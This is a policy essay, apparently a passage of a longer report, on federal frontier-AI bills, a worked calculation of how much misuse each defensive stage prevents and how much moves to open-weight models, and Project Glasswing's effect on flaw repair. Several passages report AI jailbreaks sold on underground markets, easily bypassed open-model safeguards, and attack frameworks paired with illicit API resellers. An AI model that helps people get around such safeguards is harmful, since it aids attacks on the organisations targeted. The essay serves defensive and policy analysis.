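An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, the Great American AI Act from June, would have restricted state laws for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version introduced in July, which still aimed for uniform national rules, with risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, and heavier duties for larger developers. The revised bill, like the other two, would leave stronger state laws in place.

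Its use of independent testers resembles Ball's plan. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. He supported an earlier version because it would create "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition could produce better tests, but it also gives testers a reason to be lenient so that they win developers' business. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government staff, which works only if the government can recruit enough experts.

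All three proposals concentrate on the most dangerous models, so they are much better suited to preventing a biological attack than fraud. A model that can write a convincing letter from a bank is not dangerous enough to block. Testing before release also cannot show whether a developer will still be reading its alerts six months later. To check that, a regulator would have to inspect how the company monitors accounts as well as what its model can do.

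The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover a break-in that a criminal ordered, so the victim would still depend on ordinary negligence law. Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

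## Which stage prevents the most harm, and how much misuse moves elsewhere?

The three federal bills rely mainly on testing models before release. Whether they should depends on how much harm each stage prevents, and no developer has published enough data to measure this. A small calculation with invented figures can still show which facts matter most.

### Three layers of protection

Suppose people try to misuse a hosted model 1,000 times, and each attempt would do one unit of harm if nothing stopped it. Safeguards built in before release block 90% of the attempts, leaving 100. Detection stops half of those, leaving 50. A quick response halves the damage from the rest, so 25 units of harm remain:

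1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25

Design is the most valuable layer in this example only because it is assumed to be the strongest. Without it, 250 units would remain, compared with 50 without detection or without response. Since the layers multiply, halving the failures of any one of them halves the total. For example, 12.5 units remain if the safeguards let through 5% of attempts instead of 10%, or if detection misses 25% instead of 50%. A developer should therefore improve whichever layer it can improve most cheaply, even if another layer blocks more attempts.

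The people who get past the safeguards are also probably more skilled than those who don't, and so better at avoiding detection. If detection stops only 20% of them, 80 attempts succeed, and 40 units of harm remain after the response. A developer that tested its detector on typical users would overestimate how well it works on the few who reach it.

### When blocked users go elsewhere

So far the calculation assumes that the 900 blocked users give up, but some will try another model, which is called displacement. Suppose 30% of the 900 move to an unguarded model that is 70% as useful for their purpose, where no developer can detect or respond to what they do. They add 189 units of harm (900 × 0.3 × 0.7).

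| Assumption | Harm through the guarded model | Harm through the unguarded model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection works equally well on everyone | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Those who get through are harder to detect | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 30% of blocked users move | 25 | 189 | 214 |
| Both of these problems | 40 | 189 | 229 |

Displacement matters much more than any other assumption here. If 4% of the blocked users moved elsewhere, they would do about as much harm as everyone who got past all three layers. In the third row, halving the share of users who move would reduce the total from 214 to about 120, while a perfect detector would reduce it only to 189.

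Blocking a user prevents about two-fifths of the harm they would do on average if the safeguards let them in. A blocked user does 0.21 units of harm elsewhere (0.3 × 0.7). A user who gets in still faces detection and response, and does about 0.36 units on average, including the harm that users do elsewhere after the detector catches them. Leaving out that harm lowers the average to 0.25 and makes blocking seem hardly worthwhile.

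The 30% and 70% figures are guesses. The 30% depends on how many attackers use the alternatives, and the 70% depends on how good those alternatives are.

### How good are the alternatives?

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with everything else available to them. Uplift, by contrast, compares having an AI system with having none. If an open-weight model is already 70% as useful to an attacker as a hosted one, the hosted model may still give a beginner a lot of uplift, but its marginal contribution is only the remaining 30%.

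Marginal risk helps show whether a safeguard would prevent anything. It can also mislead, because each release changes what the next one is compared with. If five developers in turn release models that are each 10% more useful to attackers than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the fifth model is 61% more useful to attackers than the original model. Regulators would miss this increase if they looked only at marginal risk, so they should also compare new models with a fixed starting point.

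Few published measurements exist of the gap between open-weight and hosted models. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had come out one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Open-weight models could be more than two months behind, because hosted models may have reached Kimi's level well before those two came out, and Kimi was weakest at the skills an attacker needs most against a target with no known flaws. The AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber at hacking, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

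Many attacks don't require the best model. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that older open models such as DeepSeek work well enough for many attackers, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. Much of the skill comes from the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and guides its next steps. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the way a website passed requests to its database.

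The 70% is therefore probably too low for an attack on a badly maintained website or for a fraudster who needs a polite letter, and it may be too high for an attack on a well-defended bank. The leading models are also still improving, so open-weight models can catch up with last spring's best hosted model and still be well behind the newest ones. On 1 December the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)).

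### Have attackers moved?

In July 2026, safeguards seemed unlikely to push much misuse elsewhere. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which required considerable expertise and computing power. Underground markets were selling jailbroken versions of the leading models, which suggests that many criminals would rather get around the safeguards than do without the models.

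By November more attackers had found another way. On the 24th the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were combining agent frameworks, ready-made tools that security teams had originally built to test their own defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

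The NCSC found that these attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their agents used familiar tools. The agents changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks. An agent works through every system a target has connected to the internet, learns from its failures and keeps trying. The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to notice, although future frameworks might be stealthier.

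This is good evidence that attackers can manage without legitimate access to a leading hosted model, but weaker evidence about how many blocked users move elsewhere. The NCSC did not say how many attacks there were, or what share used open models rather than resold access. Some attackers may never have tried a model with safeguards, or may have chosen an open one because it was cheap. When attackers buy resold access, their requests still reach the developer's servers, so the developer still has a chance to detect the misuse.

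One developer's records cannot show how much misuse moves elsewhere, because they cover only its own models, as Mishcon de Reya points out about Anthropic. A better test would compare victims' reports and the developer's own count of misuse before and after it tightens one safeguard, such as its limits on code for breaking into computer systems. If victims report fewer attacks of that kind, some of the blocked users have given up. If only the developer's count falls, they have probably gone elsewhere.

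The share of misusers who move elsewhere can also change. In July, the two obstacles were expertise and computing power. Frameworks like Artex reduce the expertise that an open model requires, and cheap resold access removes the need for computing power. A developer that justifies its safeguards with last year's share may therefore overestimate how much harm they prevent.

### Buying time with Project Glasswing

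If attackers will eventually get similar abilities from another model, a safeguard delays their attacks more than it prevents them. The delay still helps if defenders use it to repair their systems.

This was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. From 7 April 2026, organisations that maintain important software could use the restricted Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. The programme had about 50 partners within weeks and later added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

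How much time this gained depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding flaws in software from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests into one scale and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the evidence sceptics used to argue that the two models were equally good came from an early version of Mythos Preview, and some came from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

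At the earlier rate of progress, leading models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. Open-weight models would probably have taken longer. Selected defenders had sole access to such a model for a much shorter period, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. From then on, defenders depended on Fable 5's safeguards to keep its strongest abilities away from attackers.

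The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was notably better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

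If older models could already find these flaws, attackers could find them too. Glasswing would then have given defenders less of a head start in finding flaws than in learning which ones an attacker could exploit.

### How many flaws have been repaired?

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the figures from May:

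| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were repaired doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. The reported flaws are only a fraction of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had found by November, because people have to check most of them before reporting them. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to write repairs.

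The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 repairs marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and notes that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports. It also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were genuine. That figure includes real flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainers will probably never fix, so it is a better measure of the findings' accuracy than of their usefulness.

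Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and found only part of it justified. The dashboard covers only open-source projects. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repair their own products, outsiders usually cannot count the repairs. Where partners have published figures, progress looks much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. Companies using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

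Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. It partly addresses the problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, which anyone can check against the details once Anthropic releases them.

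The delay therefore seems to have helped organisations that own their code and employ people to repair it. It has helped volunteer projects, which other companies build their products on, much less. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its vetting programme to create three levels of access. But experts still saw repair as the main obstacle, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Paying people to write and test repairs might now do more good than another thousand bug reports.

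### What outside defenders gain from each stage

Each stage also affects what defenders outside the company can do. Safeguards built in before release give them time, but only until a model without safeguards becomes as capable. An organisation that doesn't know which of its systems are exposed can make little use of that time.

A developer that detects an agent scanning hospitals can warn other hospitals as well as the one under attack, so they can check their systems before the attacker reaches them. This advantage of hosted models is lost when an attacker moves to an open-weight model. The only early signs are then in the target's own records, though the noisy frameworks described in the NCSC's warning leave plenty of them.

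After an attack, the developer can tell other organisations what to search for. However, the traditional clues are becoming less useful, both because agents can rebuild detected malware and because, analysts told Johnson, hackers increasingly write new software for each victim.

That leaves descriptions of behaviour, which are harder to share than a list of malicious files. Guru and colleagues point out that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue had no codes for an agent that chooses its own next step or runs a whole attack without supervision. Anthropic has been discussing additions with MITRE. Until MITRE adds them, two companies may describe the same kind of agent in different terms.

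### Who can prevent an attack most cheaply?

In the earlier example of the stolen company files, the company could have prevented the break-in by updating an old file-transfer program, which might have taken one employee an afternoon. The developer needed classifiers, investigators and a way to tell the attacker from a consultant.

The cheapest solution for one victim can cost more overall than a fix by the software's maker. Suppose 100,000 organisations run the same old program, and updating it by hand costs each of them $300 in staff time, or $30 million in total. If the maker could add automatic updates for $2 million, it could protect nearly all of them for a fifteenth of the price. The maker is also more likely to know about the flaw. Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes faster, make updates easy to install and keep reminding customers who have not installed them.

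Software makers cannot prevent every attack by themselves, because a patch protects only those who install it. Publishing a patch can even help attackers, who race to break into systems that still lack it. Other weaknesses come from how an organisation runs its network. The organisation is responsible for requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good records, and these measures help against attackers using any AI model, including one without safeguards.

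Deployers are best placed to prevent misuse when attackers get in through the deployers' own products. Anthropic reports that one criminal used ten rented computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. A deployer can avoid this by keeping its keys on its own server instead of in the app, which costs very little. A deployer also knows what its product is for. A developer may be unsure why a customer's agent is scanning a network, but a company that sells a homework helper knows that its agent should never do that.

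Banks may be able to prevent fraud at the lowest cost. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank could compare the payment with the customer's normal behaviour regardless of which model, if any, the criminal had used.

Developers have the greatest advantage in preventing harm when potential victims can do little to protect themselves. Students cannot guard against a classmate's private conversations with a chatbot, and people have no ready defense against a new virus. Developers are also better placed when an attacker's requests reveal a plan before the attacker has acted against any target. In these cases the developer may be the only party that can act early, but acting alone achieves less because some misuse moves to other systems.

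The NCSC found that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it saw, which suggests that defenders should do more of the work of preventing ordinary intrusions. But targets may not follow good practice, and many of the weaknesses have existed for years because repairing them was never urgent. Defenders also cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to the NCSC's David Chismon, quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). One likely reason is that if an AI agent crashes a hospital's server, the hospital could lose a great deal while the attacker loses little.

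Faster repairs carry the same risk. When the NCSC responded to the latest test results in December, it told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install repairs within hours. A large bank may have the staff to test an update that quickly, but a small clinic probably does not. In November, American officials were already dealing with outages apparently caused in part by the rush to install repairs. The practical answer for small organisations is often to pay a larger company to run and update their systems, which moves the work of prevention to a company that can do it for thousands of customers at once.
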